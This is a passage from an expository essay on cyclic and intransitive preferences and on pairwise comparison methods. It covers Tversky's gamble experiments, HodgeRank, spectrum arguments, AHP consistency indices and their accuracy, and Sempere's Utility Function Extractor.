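Better judges produce fewer cycles. If each of the three answers is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a cycle is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 9% when *p* is 0.9. The best and worst options are usually easier to compare than neighbours in the ranking. In the Bradley–Terry model, if the nets have three times the merit of the well and the well has three times the merit of the meals, the chance of a cycle is 11%. In this model, a cycle is equally likely to run in either direction, whatever the merits are, so if most of a judge's cycles run the same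 way, this kind of noise is probably not the cause.

### Differences too small to notice

A judge who cannot detect small differences will call many pairs equal, and these ties are not transitive. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) develops a theory of preference that allows for this. Luce's best-known example, which Suzuki (2010) retells in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, uses 401 cups of coffee. The first cup contains one cube of sugar, each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, and the last contains five cubes. Someone who likes one cube better than five will be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, but not between the first and the last.

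In the example, a judge prefers *x* to *y* only if the value of *x* exceeds the value of *y* by more than a threshold δ. Let δ be 1 and let A, B and C have values of 2, 1.2 and 0.4. Then A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. Luce called this pattern a *semiorder*. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* describes the usual assumption, that indifference is transitive, as an idealization that sets the threshold to zero.

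Strict preferences never form a cycle under Luce's rule, since the preferred item always has the higher value. But treating ties as exact equalities causes errors. If the coffee drinker records each tie as a ratio of 1, the 400 ratios multiply to 1, which implies that the first and last cups are equal. In sugar content, each ratio is wrong by only about 0.4% on average, but the errors are all in the same direction and compound to a factor of five.

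Forbidding ties creates real cycles. If a judge can reliably tell that A beats C but has to guess between A and B and between B and C, the guesses will put B above A and C above B one time in four, which forms a cycle with the judgment that A beats C. Deciding all three comparisons by coin flip would produce cycles equally often, but they could run in either direction, while these always run in the same one. Letting judges answer "no difference" avoids these cycles.

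### Several criteria

Cycles can also arise when each criterion gives a perfectly good ranking. Suppose the foundation ranks three projects on health, local jobs and education.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Nets | Well | Meals |
| Local jobs | Well | Meals | Nets |
| Education | Meals | Nets | Well |

If each comparison goes to the project that is better on more criteria, the nets beat the well, the well beats the meals and the meals beat the nets, each by two criteria to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same kind of cycle in 1785, with voters instead of criteria.

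The cycle comes from counting wins and ignoring their size. If the foundation scored each project on each criterion and added the scores, no cycle could occur. Averaging several judges' log ratios also prevents cycles if each judge's ratios are consistent, because each log ratio is then a difference between two values, and the average of these differences is a difference between two average values. Majority votes by the same judges on the same pairs could still form a cycle.

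### A switch of criterion

A single judge can produce a cycle by using one criterion for some pairs and another for the rest. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise. The employer picks the applicant with the higher IQ if the scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise picks the one with more experience. Suppose applicant A has an IQ of 120 and six years' experience, B has 123 and four years, and C has 126 and two years. The employer picks A over B and B over C on experience, but C over A on IQ.

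A judge can also produce cycles while using all the information in every comparison. Suppose three projects score (0, 1, 3), (3, 0, 1) and (1, 3, 0) on three criteria, and the judge compares them criterion by criterion, counting a gap of 1 as 1 point, a gap of 2 as 4 and a gap of 3 as 9. The second project beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third, each by 9 points to 5. Tversky proved that with three or more criteria, this way of comparing is sure to be transitive only if the points are proportional to the gaps. In that case it gives the same answers as comparing the projects' total scores.

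To see whether people really choose in cycles, Tversky designed five gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

He printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chances only as the black part of a disc, so that small differences in probability would be easy to ignore. He expected some people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles and the better odds when comparing distant ones. In a preliminary session, 8 of 18 Harvard students did this. Those eight came back for five weekly sessions and chose between each pair 20 times.

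One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight students had cycles in their majority choices, all in the direction Tversky had predicted, and he judged five of the six cases statistically significant. One student explained that he took the higher prize when the chances of winning were close and the better chance when they were far apart. When asked whether this could make his choices intransitive, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

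The number of cycles depended on how Tversky spaced the gambles. Among 36 new students, 13 showed the predicted pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did when he doubled the gaps in probability, and 8 did when he reduced the gaps between prizes. In a second experiment, 15 preselected students compared college applicants, and 31% of the groups of three applicants contained a cycle. Tversky calculated that noisy but transitive preferences would have produced about 20%, and the switching rule about 30%. One student said "I must have made a mistake somewhere" when he saw his cycles, but after hearing the rule explained, he called it a reasonable way to choose.

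### Cyclic preferences or changing ones

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, dispute this interpretation. They describe an academic adviser who always meets her student at whichever of three places is nearest. On Mondays she ranks them A, B, C, on Wednesdays B, C, A, and on Fridays C, A, B. Over a term she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle although she has a clear ranking every day. This is Condorcet's paradox again, with days in place of voters. Asking her more times would not remove the cycle, because it does not come from noise.

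Regenwetter and colleagues propose a different test. If a person has a transitive ranking at every moment, then whenever they prefer *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, they also prefer *x* to *z*. Someone who chooses *x* over *y* 90% of the time and *y* over *z* 90% of the time must hold both preferences at once at least 80% of the time, and so must choose *x* over *z* at least that often. In general,

*P*(*x* over *y*) + *P*(*y* over *z*) − *P*(*x* over *z*) ≤ 1.

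The adviser's choices satisfy the inequality, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1. Tversky's student chose a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60%, so he should have chosen a over e at least 30% of the time, but he did so only 15% of the time. With 20 choices per pair, chance could easily explain a shortfall of that size. Six of Tversky's eight students violated at least one such inequality, but only one did so by a statistically significant amount.

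Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not preselected, using Tversky's gambles at updated prices and two new sets of gambles. Of the 54 sets of choices, 36 satisfied every inequality and only two broke them significantly, both from the same student. According to *Risky Decision Making* (2016), other recent attempts to replicate Tversky's study did not find his pattern either.

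These results make stable cycles look much less common than Tversky's experiment suggested, and a cycle in someone's majority choices is weak evidence that they ever held cyclic preferences. But the results don't prove that the students' preferences were transitive. Regenwetter and colleagues concede that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also fit the data, and when a student describes the switching rule in his own words, that is some evidence that he used it. The test might also miss a mild form of switching.

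The number of cycles is a poor measure of how far a person's comparisons are from a consistent ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues give an example in which someone compares 102 items consistently with a ranking, except for one reversed pair. If the two items are two places apart in the ranking, the reversal creates one cycle. If they are the first and last items, it creates 100.

### How a ranking method absorbs a cycle

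A method that has to output a ranking will do so even when the judgments are cyclic. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, propose keeping the cyclic part of the judgments. Their method, HodgeRank, treats judgments as flows between items and uses a result from mathematics to separate a flow into a part that runs downhill and a part that circulates. The downhill part gives the ranking and is the same as the least-squares fit to log ratios.

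Suppose the officer judges the nets to be worth 4 wells, the well 1.6 times the meals, and the meals 1.25 times the nets. Consistent ratios would multiply to 1 around the loop, so their natural logs would add up to zero. Here the ratios multiply to 8, and the logs add up to 2.08. Jiang and colleagues call this sum the *curl*. HodgeRank assigns a third of it, 0.69, to each comparison as the cyclic part, and subtracting that part from each log leaves consistent ratios.

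| Comparison | Judged ratio | Log | Cyclic part | Ranking part | Fitted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets to well | 4 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2 |
| Well to meals | 1.6 | 0.47 | 0.69 | −0.22 | 0.8 |
| Meals to nets | 1.25 | 0.22 | 0.69 | −0.47 | 0.625 |

AHP's geometric-mean method gives the same result because the officer compared every pair. The meals are worth 1.25 times as much as the well, and the nets are worth twice as much as the well.

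The fitted values reverse two of the officer's three judgments. They put the nets above the meals and the meals above the well, but the officer judged the meals to be worth more than the nets and the well more than the meals. A reader cannot tell from the fitted values 2, 1.25 and 1 that the judgments were cyclic, so Jiang and colleagues also report the *cyclicity ratio*, which is the sum of the squared cyclic parts divided by the sum of the squared logs. The ratio is 1.44/2.19, or 66%, here, and only about 1% for the officer's original ring of four judgments, where the two routes from nets to library gave 24 and 12.

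Another way to resolve a cycle is Kemeny's rule, from voting theory, which selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise preferences. With a single cycle of three, three rankings each contradict one preference, so they tie. If the officer breaks the tie by overruling the weakest judgment, that the meals are worth 1.25 times the nets, the ranking becomes nets, well, meals. HodgeRank puts the well last, given the same three judgments.

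The ring contains no three projects that the officer all compared with one another, so checking every such triangle would find no inconsistency, even though the ratios disagree around the whole loop. Jiang and colleagues call this kind of remainder *harmonic* and separate it from the part that triangles reveal. If the harmonic part is small, they suggest trusting the ranking of items that are far apart but not of close neighbours. For example, a group of gourmets' preferences might form one cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but the group might still agree that everything in the second set is better than anything in the first.

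They tried the method on Netflix ratings of six films, comparing two films only when the same customer had rated both in the same month. For each pair, they divided the cyclic part by the fitted difference, so a value above 1 means the cycle outweighs the ranking. In the officer's example, this value is 0.69/0.22, or about 3, for the well and the meals. Among the films, it exceeded 1 only for *Witness* and *October Sky*, reaching 3.6 in one triangle and 4.1 in another. The order of those two films also changed with the scoring method. The cyclicity ratio was 0.30 when the researchers recorded only which film each customer rated higher. The ratio of 1.15 they report for another scoring method must be a mistake, because the cyclic part cannot be larger than the whole.

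Trading corrects cycles in exchange rates, but judgments of value have no such correction. Fanuel and Suykens (2015), in *Deformed Laplacians and spectral ranking in directed networks*, compare the fitted values to a universal currency in which every item has a price. Jiang and colleagues checked the rates between seven real currencies and found no cycles beyond rounding error. If there were one, traders could profit by exchanging money around the loop, and their trades would soon close the gap.

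### The spectrum argument

Jiang and colleagues warn that a cycle may be a real feature of the judgments rather than noise. Some philosophers go further and argue that the things being compared can themselves form a cycle in value. Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin support this with *spectrum arguments*, which are long chains of comparisons that each look correct.

Most people would say that a year of agony is better than a pain that is 10% milder but lasts twice as long. If each step makes the pain another 10% milder and doubles its length, then after 40 steps it is about 1.5% as intense as the original and lasts about a trillion years. If every step made things worse and "worse than" is transitive, this mild ache must be worse than the year of agony. Yet many people judge the year of agony to be worse. Temkin and others make similar arguments about populations, where each step adds many people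 and slightly lowers everyone's quality of life.

Random error cannot plausibly explain such a conflict. Suppose each pain lasts twice as long as the one before at 90% of the intensity, and a judge therefore rates it 1.8 times as bad. The chain then makes the final ache 16 billion times as bad as the initial agony. If the judge says directly that the agony is 1,000 times as bad as the ache, the logs around the loop add up to 30.4. With 41 independent judgments and the usual *s* of 0.3, random error would typically produce a total of about 1.9.

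Least squares would still produce a ranking. It would spread the 30.4 evenly over the 41 judgments, or 0.74 each, which is more than the log of 1.8. All 40 steps would therefore reverse, making each longer pain slightly less bad than the one before, and the agony would end up about 480 times as bad as the ache. The one direct judgment outweighs the 40 steps because a chain of 40 judgments has 40 times the variance of a single judgment. This weighting is sensible if the errors are random, but here it lets the number of steps in the chain decide a philosophical dispute.

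In 1990 Warren Quinn described a related puzzle, the *self-torturer*. A man wears a medical device that applies an electric current to his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting for $10,000, but he can never turn it back down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so taking the money always seems better. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

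The self-torturer combines Luce's threshold with Tversky's switch of criterion. He chooses by pain when he can feel a difference in it, and otherwise by money.

### What could be wrong with the chain

Rachels and Temkin conclude that "better than" is not transitive. Temkin argues that different considerations matter in different comparisons. Duration matters most when comparing two pains of similar intensity, but intensity matters most when comparing agony with a mild ache. On this view, an option has no fixed value across comparisons, so nobody can rank the whole spectrum, and multiplying ratios along it is meaningless. Someone choosing between two treatments should compare them directly. If three or more options form a cycle, direct comparisons don't settle the choice, and they need a further rule.

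The standard objection to cyclic preferences is the *money pump*. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a small fee to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. They would then have C again, minus three fees. The argument shows that acting on cyclic preferences one pair at a time is risky, but not that they always lead to losses, because a person who saw this coming could refuse the first swap.

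Many philosophers compare the spectrum to the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Suzuki connects Luce's coffee cups with the same paradox. It also fits the self-torturer. If he would give up $10 million to undo 1,000 settings, then avoiding the pain of each setting is worth more than $10,000 to him on average, even though he values that pain at zero when he judges settings one at a time. He could detect some of this pain by comparing neighbouring settings with a third. Setting 500 might feel the same as setting 480 while setting 501 feels worse. A ranking should therefore never count "no noticeable difference" as a ratio of exactly 1, and judges should also compare items several steps apart. Quinn's advice was to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it.

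The comparison with the heap is less convincing for the pains, because a person who judges that twice the duration outweighs a 10% reduction in intensity can feel the difference and has a reason for the judgment. Temkin rejects the comparison partly on these grounds. Anyone who rejects it but wants to keep transitivity must say that at least one of the 41 judgments is false.

The false judgment might be the direct comparison between the agony and the ache. Nobody can imagine a trillion years of anything, and people may be treating it as "a very long time". If so, the ranking should follow the chain and drop the direct judgment. Alternatively, one of the steps in the chain might be false even though none looks false, perhaps because no duration of mild pain can be as bad as agony. In that case, the ranking should follow the direct judgment. The chain would still be useful for comparing pains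 on the same side of the false step, but not across it, and nobody knows where that step is. Both views allow a complete ranking, but whether the agony or the ache ranks as worse depends on the view chosen, so whoever makes the ranking should state which judgments they overruled.

Ruth Chang offers a way to give up the complete ranking without accepting cycles. She argues that two things can be *on a par*: comparable, but neither better than the other nor equal to it. For example, it is hard to say that Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, or the reverse. If they were equally creative, a slight increase in Mozart's creativity would make him the more creative of the two, and that doesn't seem right either.

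Other philosophers call such pairs incomparable. Chang replies that Mozart was clearly more creative than a talentless sculptor. If the sculptor improved in tiny steps until he matched Michelangelo, no single step would seem big enough to make him and Mozart incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo should be comparable too. This argument invites the same suspicion as the paradox of the heap, where small steps that each seem harmless lead to a false conclusion. Critics also suggest that apparent parity is only vagueness or missing information.

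If some neighbouring pains in the spectrum are on a par or incomparable, the chain breaks at those steps and can't be used to compare its two ends. Accepting this still means giving up some judgments that seemed clear, since people thought each longer pain was worse. A ranking that allows for parity has to be partial, placing some projects above others but leaving some pairs unranked. It must not record the unranked pairs as ties or multiply comparisons through them. A single numerical score per project cannot represent such a ranking.

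A board can check whether an apparent tie is just a difference too small to notice. Suppose it cannot choose between a library and a theatre. It improves the library plan until it clearly prefers the second version to the original, then improves it again until it clearly prefers the third version to the second. Under Luce's rule, the third version is more than two thresholds above the original, so the theatre cannot be within one threshold of both. The board must therefore prefer either the third version to the theatre or the theatre to the original. If it has neither preference, a single fixed threshold does not explain the tie. The two projects may be on a par, or the board may just find unlike things harder to compare than similar ones.

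## What consistency checks can and cannot detect

Ratios can contradict one another without forming a cycle. The family in Saaty's school example rated learning 4 times as important as friends, and friends 7 times as important as school life. Learning should then be 28 times as important as school life, but they rated it only 3 times as important. If the criteria have true weights at all, at least one of these ratios is wrong. Even ratios that agree perfectly with one another can be badly wrong.

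### Saaty's consistency ratio

Saaty's *consistency index* is based on how far λ from his eigenvector method, usually written λmax, exceeds the number of items, *n*:

CI = (λmax − *n*)/(*n* − 1).

To find out what counts as a large index, Saaty filled 50 tables of each size with random numbers from his 1-to-9 scale and their reciprocals, then averaged the indices for each size. The average was 0.42 for three items and 1.15 for six. The *consistency ratio* is a judge's index divided by the random average for the same number of items. Saaty suggested it should be "of the order of 0.1", and 10% has since become the usual limit.

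| Saaty's example | Items | λmax | Index | Random average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City distances | 6 | 6.45 | 0.09 | 1.15 | 0.08 |
| National wealth | 7 | 7.61 | 0.10 | 1.35 | 0.08 |
| School criteria | 6 | 7.49 | 0.30 | 1.15 | 0.26 |

The school criteria clearly fail the consistency check. Saaty says this would normally be a reason to reconsider the judgments, but the family left them unchanged.

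Some inconsistency is unavoidable on a scale of whole numbers and their reciprocals. According to *Size independence of consistency index for pairwise comparison matrices* (2026), only 343 of the 24 million possible tables for four items are perfectly consistent. The same paper questions whether a limit of 0.1 means the same thing for tables of different sizes. A rough calculation suggests it doesn't. If a judge's log errors are independent with a standard deviation *s* of 0.9, about the figure for the school family, a table of three items would pass about 42% of the time and a table of six items about 6% of the time. The smaller table passes more often because it has only one independent check, which a noisy judge can easily pass by luck.

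### Loops that fail to close

Inconsistency is easier to interpret when measured as the gap around each loop of log ratios, which Jiang and colleagues call the curl. The ratios for learning, friends and school life are inconsistent by a factor of 28/3, or about 9.3, so the gap is its natural logarithm, about 2.2.

The *geometric consistency index*, which Grzybowski (2015), in *New results on inconsistency indices*, attributes to Crawford and Williams, combines these gaps into one number. It compares each judged log ratio with the fitted one from the geometric-mean weights:

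GCI = 2/((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)) × Σ(log *a*ᵢⱼ − log *w*ᵢ + log *w*ⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs. The fraction in front is one over the number of independent checks, so the index is the same estimate of *s*² that Calvo Pascual and Mazurek use. For the school criteria it is 0.79, which gives an *s* of 0.89. For the city distances it is 0.26, which gives 0.51.

For six items, Saaty's limit of 0.1 on the consistency ratio corresponds to an *s* of about 0.6, which means the judge is typically off by a factor of 1.8 on each comparison. A judge with the *s* of 0.3 used in earlier examples would usually have a ratio of about 0.03.

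Both indices average over the whole table, so the five-option table of Ishizaka and Siraj could pass with a ratio of 0.07 despite containing an eightfold contradiction. Waldemar Koczkodaj's index uses only the worst loop. If that loop misses by a factor of *f*, the index is 1 − 1/*f*, which is 0.875 for the eightfold contradiction. But the usual limit of 1/3 allows a miss by a factor of at most 1.5. With an *s* of 0.3, nearly half of all loops would miss by more than that, so even a careful judge of six items would almost always fail.

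### The visible and invisible parts of error

Suppose the true ratios are 2 for nets to the well, 2 for the well to school meals, and 4 for nets to school meals. The table shows three ways the officer could get them wrong.

| Mistake | Nets to well | Well to meals | Nets to meals | Loop misses by | Fitted nets to meals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| First ratio doubled | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5.0 |
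| Last ratio halved | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Nets overrated throughout | 4 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 8 |

The second and third rows are equally inconsistent, but one makes the nets look too valuable relative to the meals and the other makes them look not valuable enough. The last row is perfectly consistent and has the largest error.

The same thing happens with any number of items. Write *e*ᵢⱼ for the log error in comparing item *i* with item *j*, and let *d*ᵢ be the average of item *i*'s errors, counting its comparison with itself as zero:

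*d*ᵢ = (*e*ᵢ₁ + *e*ᵢ₂ + … + *e*ᵢₙ)/*n*.

Each error then splits into two parts:

*e*ᵢⱼ = (*d*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ) + *r*ᵢⱼ.

The first part is the error a judge would make if their values were consistent but different, with the log value of each item *i* off by *d*ᵢ. This error cancels around every loop, because (*d*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ) + (*d*ⱼ − *d*ₖ) + (*d*ₖ − *d*ᵢ) = 0. The loop gaps therefore depend only on the remainder, *r*.

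The remainder, in turn, has no effect on the geometric-mean weights. Those weights depend on each item's average log ratio, and the remainders for each item add up to zero. So every fitted log value is wrong by exactly *d*ᵢ, and no loop contains any trace of *d*. (Under Saaty's eigenvector method the remainder can shift the weights a little.)

*Efficient tensor bases for pairwise comparisons* (2026) credits the split to Fedrizzi, Brunelli and Caprila, who call the second part "totally inconsistent". Çarboğa, Koczkodaj and Yaylı (2026) count the dimensions of this part in *Recursive Multilevel Decomposition of Pairwise Comparison Matrices*. Six items have fifteen pairs, so the errors have fifteen dimensions. The *d*'s add up to zero, so only five of them can vary freely, which leaves ten dimensions for the second part. A consistency check can detect error in those ten dimensions but not in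 the other five, which contain all the error in the weights. With nine items, it can detect error in 28 of 36 dimensions, but all the error in the weights is still in the other eight.

How much information the visible part gives about the invisible part depends on the kind of error. Suppose the errors are independent, follow a bell curve and all have the same *s*. They are then spread evenly over all fifteen dimensions, and the visible and invisible parts are statistically independent because they are at right angles. The ten visible dimensions give an estimate of *s* that is typically accurate to within about 22%. This estimate gives a margin of error for the ranking, since each fitted log ratio has a variance of *s*²/3. But the visible part gives no other information about the size of the error in this particular ranking, and none about its direction.

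If a thousand judges with the same *s* compared the same six items, some tables would by luck be more consistent than others, but no more accurate on average. Consistency predicts accuracy only when judges differ in how noisy they are, because a more consistent table is then more likely to come from a less noisy judge.

### Two tables with the same ratio

Saaty's distance and wealth examples have known answers, so we can calculate both parts of the error. In the table, each *s* comes from dividing the squared errors by the number of dimensions they occupy. If the errors were purely random, the two estimates for each example should be similar.

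| | City distances | National wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency ratio | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| *s* from the visible part | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| *s* from the invisible part | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Largest relative error in a weight | Montreal, 0.027 instead of 0.019 | China, 0.021 instead of 0.043 |

The inconsistency gives a fair estimate of the error in the weights for the cities but much too low an estimate for national wealth, mostly because the judgments consistently rated China too low. Random error alone would exceed the estimate by that much about 6% of the time, so a systematic error is likely but not certain.

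The result also depends on the figure used for China's gross national product. Saaty used $120 billion but mentions estimates from $74 billion to $128 billion. With $74 billion, the *s* from the invisible part would be 0.46, in line with the visible part. The judgments would then have been much more accurate, but their consistency ratio would still have been 0.08.

Saaty warned that making a table more consistent does not necessarily bring its weights closer to the truth, and that judgments can be consistent and still correspond poorly to reality.

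### Errors that pass every check

Consistency checks cannot detect some errors. If a judge always misjudges an item's value by the same factor, or compresses every ratio by the same power, the comparisons around any loop remain consistent. A tree of comparisons has no loops, so these checks cannot detect any error in it.

Rounding can also produce errors that a consistency check doesn't detect. Grzybowski gives an example with true weights of 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. A judge who knows these weights exactly but has to round each ratio to Saaty's scale produces a perfectly consistent table with weights of 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The average relative error is 11%, and the table wrongly shows the first two items as equal, and the last two as equal.

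Other biases affect consistency checks but are hard to distinguish from random error. If a judge overstates every lead by 5%, each loop of three comparisons is off by 5%. With an *s* of 0.3, random error alone puts a typical loop off by 68%.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

In *On estimation of priority vectors derived from inconsistent pairwise comparison matrices*, Kazibudzki (2022) calls the link between consistent judgments and accurate weights a "purely heuristic" assumption. Researchers have tested this assumption mainly by simulation, where they know the true weights.

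An extra mistake can make the weights more accurate. In one of Grzybowski's examples, a judge compares four items and gets two of the six ratios wrong, even allowing for rounding, which leaves the weights off by 19% on average. If the judge gets a third ratio wrong, the average error falls to 10% because the mistakes partly cancel. But Saaty's index rises from 0.017 to 0.058, so the set of ratios that gives less accurate weights gets the better score.

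To see how common this is, Grzybowski simulated 240,000 tables of four items. He multiplied the true ratios by random factors, mostly between 0.5 and 1.5, and gave three-quarters of the tables one larger error of between 2 and 4 times. He then rounded the results to Saaty's scale and calculated the average error in the weights. These are five of his fifteen groups:

| Saaty's index | Mean error in a weight | Range of the middle 80% |
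|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.005 | 0.018 | 0.006 to 0.035 |
| 0.027 to 0.039 | 0.035 | 0.014 to 0.062 |
| 0.072 to 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.017 to 0.076 |
| 0.117 to 0.128 | 0.041 | 0.017 to 0.071 |
| Above 0.150 | 0.039 | 0.017 to 0.063 |

Very consistent tables had more accurate weights. But for four items, the customary limit corresponds to an index of about 0.085, and the error hardly changes around that point. Rejecting tables just above the limit and accepting those just below it would not have improved the weights.

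Grzybowski got better results by scoring each loop's inconsistency from 0 to 1, as in Koczkodaj's index, and averaging the scores of all the loops. With this average, the mean error rose steadily across all fifteen groups. One very large contradiction can dominate Saaty's index, but it can add only a limited amount to this average. For more than seven items, the indices performed almost equally well.

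Kazibudzki ran a similar simulation with 75,000 tables of four to nine items and another new index. The mean error rose steadily across sixteen groups of tables, from 0.018 in the most consistent group to 0.068 in the least consistent, which gives a perfect rank correlation between inconsistency and error. But that correlation is between group averages, and individual tables varied widely. In the most consistent group, one table in ten had an error above 0.034, about the median error in the seventh and eighth groups.

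Both simulations are also favourable to consistency checks because, apart from rounding, they include only independent errors in single comparisons. They leave out compression and fixed mistakes about items, both of which would add to the error without changing the indices.

Evidence from real judges is thinner because their true weights are usually unknown. Sato and Tan, in *Inconsistency Indices in Pairwise Comparisons*, asked 370 Japanese students to rank four political issues directly and also to compare them in pairs. For 68% of the students, the two rankings agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of at least 0.7. In an initial analysis, this agreement was not significantly related to the students' consistency ratios. Agreement between two rankings by the same person is a weak test of accuracy, since a mistake the person makes consistently would affect both.

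### Finding slips and confused judgments

Consistency checks work best on isolated large errors. Suppose a judge comparing six items means to enter 5 but enters 1/5, a log error of 3.2. A third of the error goes into the fitted ratio of the two items, making it wrong by a factor of 2.9, and the other two-thirds remains as a gap between that judgment and the fit. The eight other comparisons that involve either item have gaps only a quarter as large, so the bad entry stands out. This error alone pushes the consistency ratio above 0.2. In this case, an analyst can infer the direction of the error from the gaps because one large mistake explains the pattern better than fifteen moderate ones.

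In the school criteria, by contrast, the five largest gaps are all factors of between 2.5 and 3, and they involve all six criteria. In the worst loop, the family judged that friends matter 3 times as much as vocational training, that vocational training matters as much as college preparation, and that college preparation matters 5 times as much as friends. Multiplying these ratios gives 15, whereas consistent judgments would give 1. No single correction would fix the table, and the family may not have had a settled view of what some of the criteria meant.

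The gaps show which judgments conflict, but the cause is harder to identify. Çarboğa and colleagues divide the visible error into layers by removing items from the end of the list one at a time. In their five-item example, the first layer's share of the inconsistency ranged from 31% to 77% depending on the order of the list. They warn that a large share for an item does not mean the item caused the inconsistency.

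### Revising judgments until they agree

Software can make any table of judgments consistent by replacing each judgment with the ratio of the corresponding geometric-mean weights. This reduces the consistency ratio to zero but leaves the weights unchanged, so they are no more accurate than before. An automatic method that does change the weights has to alter judgments without any new information from the judge about which ones were wrong.

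People don't seem to find such repairs helpful. Linares (2009) tested an automatic method in *Are inconsistent decisions better?* *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries*, by Cavallo, Ishizaka and colleagues, describes the experiment: 18 graduate students ranked cars using AHP, an algorithm removed the inconsistencies, and most of the students said the new ranking did not represent their preferences better. Gaul and Gastes (2012), in *A note on consistency improvements of AHP paired comparison data*, also argue that adjusting judgments for consistency doesn't necessarily lead to acceptable weights.

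Asking judges to make the changes themselves could add information. Antoniades and Ishizaka (2014) tried this with 31 people in *Experimental evaluation of the effectiveness of an interactive inconsistency correction*. Participants compared five ways of travelling from Portsmouth to Gatwick airport, then the distances of five cities from Portsmouth. If someone's consistency ratio was above 10%, an analyst pointed out the most inconsistent comparison and asked whether they wanted to change it. They could refuse and move on to the next one. The experiment also produced an automatically corrected ranking as a reference.

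For the distances, the original ranking was closest to the truth for 20 people, the revised one for 9 and the automatic one for 2. Antoniades and Ishizaka conclude that revising is not worth the effort. But 13 of the 31 people made no revisions, so their original and revised rankings were the same. If those 13 are among the 20, the revised ranking was closest for 9 of the people who did revise and the original for 7, a difference too small to show that revising helped or harmed. The automatic ranking did badly either way. For the travel options, 22 people chose among the three rankings without knowing how each was made: 9 preferred the revised ranking, 7 the automatic one and 6 the original.

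Revision can do harm if judges care more about passing the check than about the items. Ishizaka and Siraj warn that people may change an answer under pressure from the software and end up with a ranking they don't want. Suppose a judge compares one of six items with each of the others, then adjusts the remaining ten answers to match. The fifteen answers now contain only the information in the first five. The consistency ratio falls to zero, but the variance of a fitted log ratio between two of the other five items rises sixfold, from *s*²/3 to 2*s*².

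Judges who revise their answers should therefore reconsider the items themselves, ideally without seeing which number would make their comparisons consistent. Analysts should also keep the original answers, because once judges have edited their answers for consistency, the remaining inconsistency no longer measures how noisy the original judgments were.

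## Eliciting relative values across orders of magnitude

Saaty's scale stops at 9, which is far too low for comparing a founding paper of information theory with a comment on an internet forum. Judges who attempt such comparisons give ratios of thousands or more, and nobody has true values to check them against. Sempere built the Utility Function Extractor, a web tool for pairwise ratio judgments, for lists whose items differ this widely in value.

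In Sempere's demonstration, a user values one report at 50 forum comments and a second report at 100 of the first. The second report should then be worth 5,000 comments, but the user says 1,000 when asked to compare them directly. An earlier run with the same items produced quite different numbers, and Sempere suggests repeating the exercise on different days to find out how much each person's answers vary.

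### Which pairs the tool chooses

The tool picks pairs by *merge sort*, a standard procedure for putting a list in order. It sorts small groups first, then merges them two at a time by repeatedly comparing the lowest remaining item in each. Sorting fifteen items this way takes at most 45 comparisons, instead of the 105 needed to compare every pair.

Any two neighbours in the final order must have been compared directly, because no other comparison could settle which is higher. The comparison graph therefore always contains a path from the least valuable item to the most valuable. Earlier merges add links between items further apart, and the number of these links depends on the list's starting order.

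If eight items start in the right order, merge sort needs only 12 comparisons, and the top item takes part in just one of them. The fitted log ratio between the top and bottom items then has a variance of 2.1*s*², where *s*² is the variance of a single direct judgment. If the list starts as 3, 7, 1, 5, 8, 2, 6, 4, merge sort needs 17 comparisons and the variance falls to 0.68*s*². Shuffling the list first is therefore worth the extra comparisons.

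Merge sort skips any comparison whose result already follows from transitivity, so the user's answers cannot form a cycle. This keeps the ranking consistent, but nobody would notice if the user's preferences were cyclic.

To calculate the values, the tool sets one item to 1 and follows paths from it to each of the others that go steadily up or steadily down in value. It then takes the geometric mean of the results for each item. If a three-link path makes B worth 60 times A, a two-link path 20 times and the direct answer 25 times, the tool reports 31. Least squares would give 28, because it puts more weight on shorter paths. Equal weighting can make the estimate worse when a path is long. Averaging a direct answer equally with a seven-link chain gives a variance of 2*s*², compared with *s*² for the direct answer alone.

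A later version accepts ranges such as "1 to 10", which it treats as a 90% interval, and summarizes each range by its mean. The mean of "1 to 10" is 4.0 and its median is 3.2. If the user gives the same judgment in the other direction, "0.1 to 1", the mean is 0.40. The product of the two means should be 1, but it is 1.6. Using medians would avoid this problem.

### Fifteen research documents

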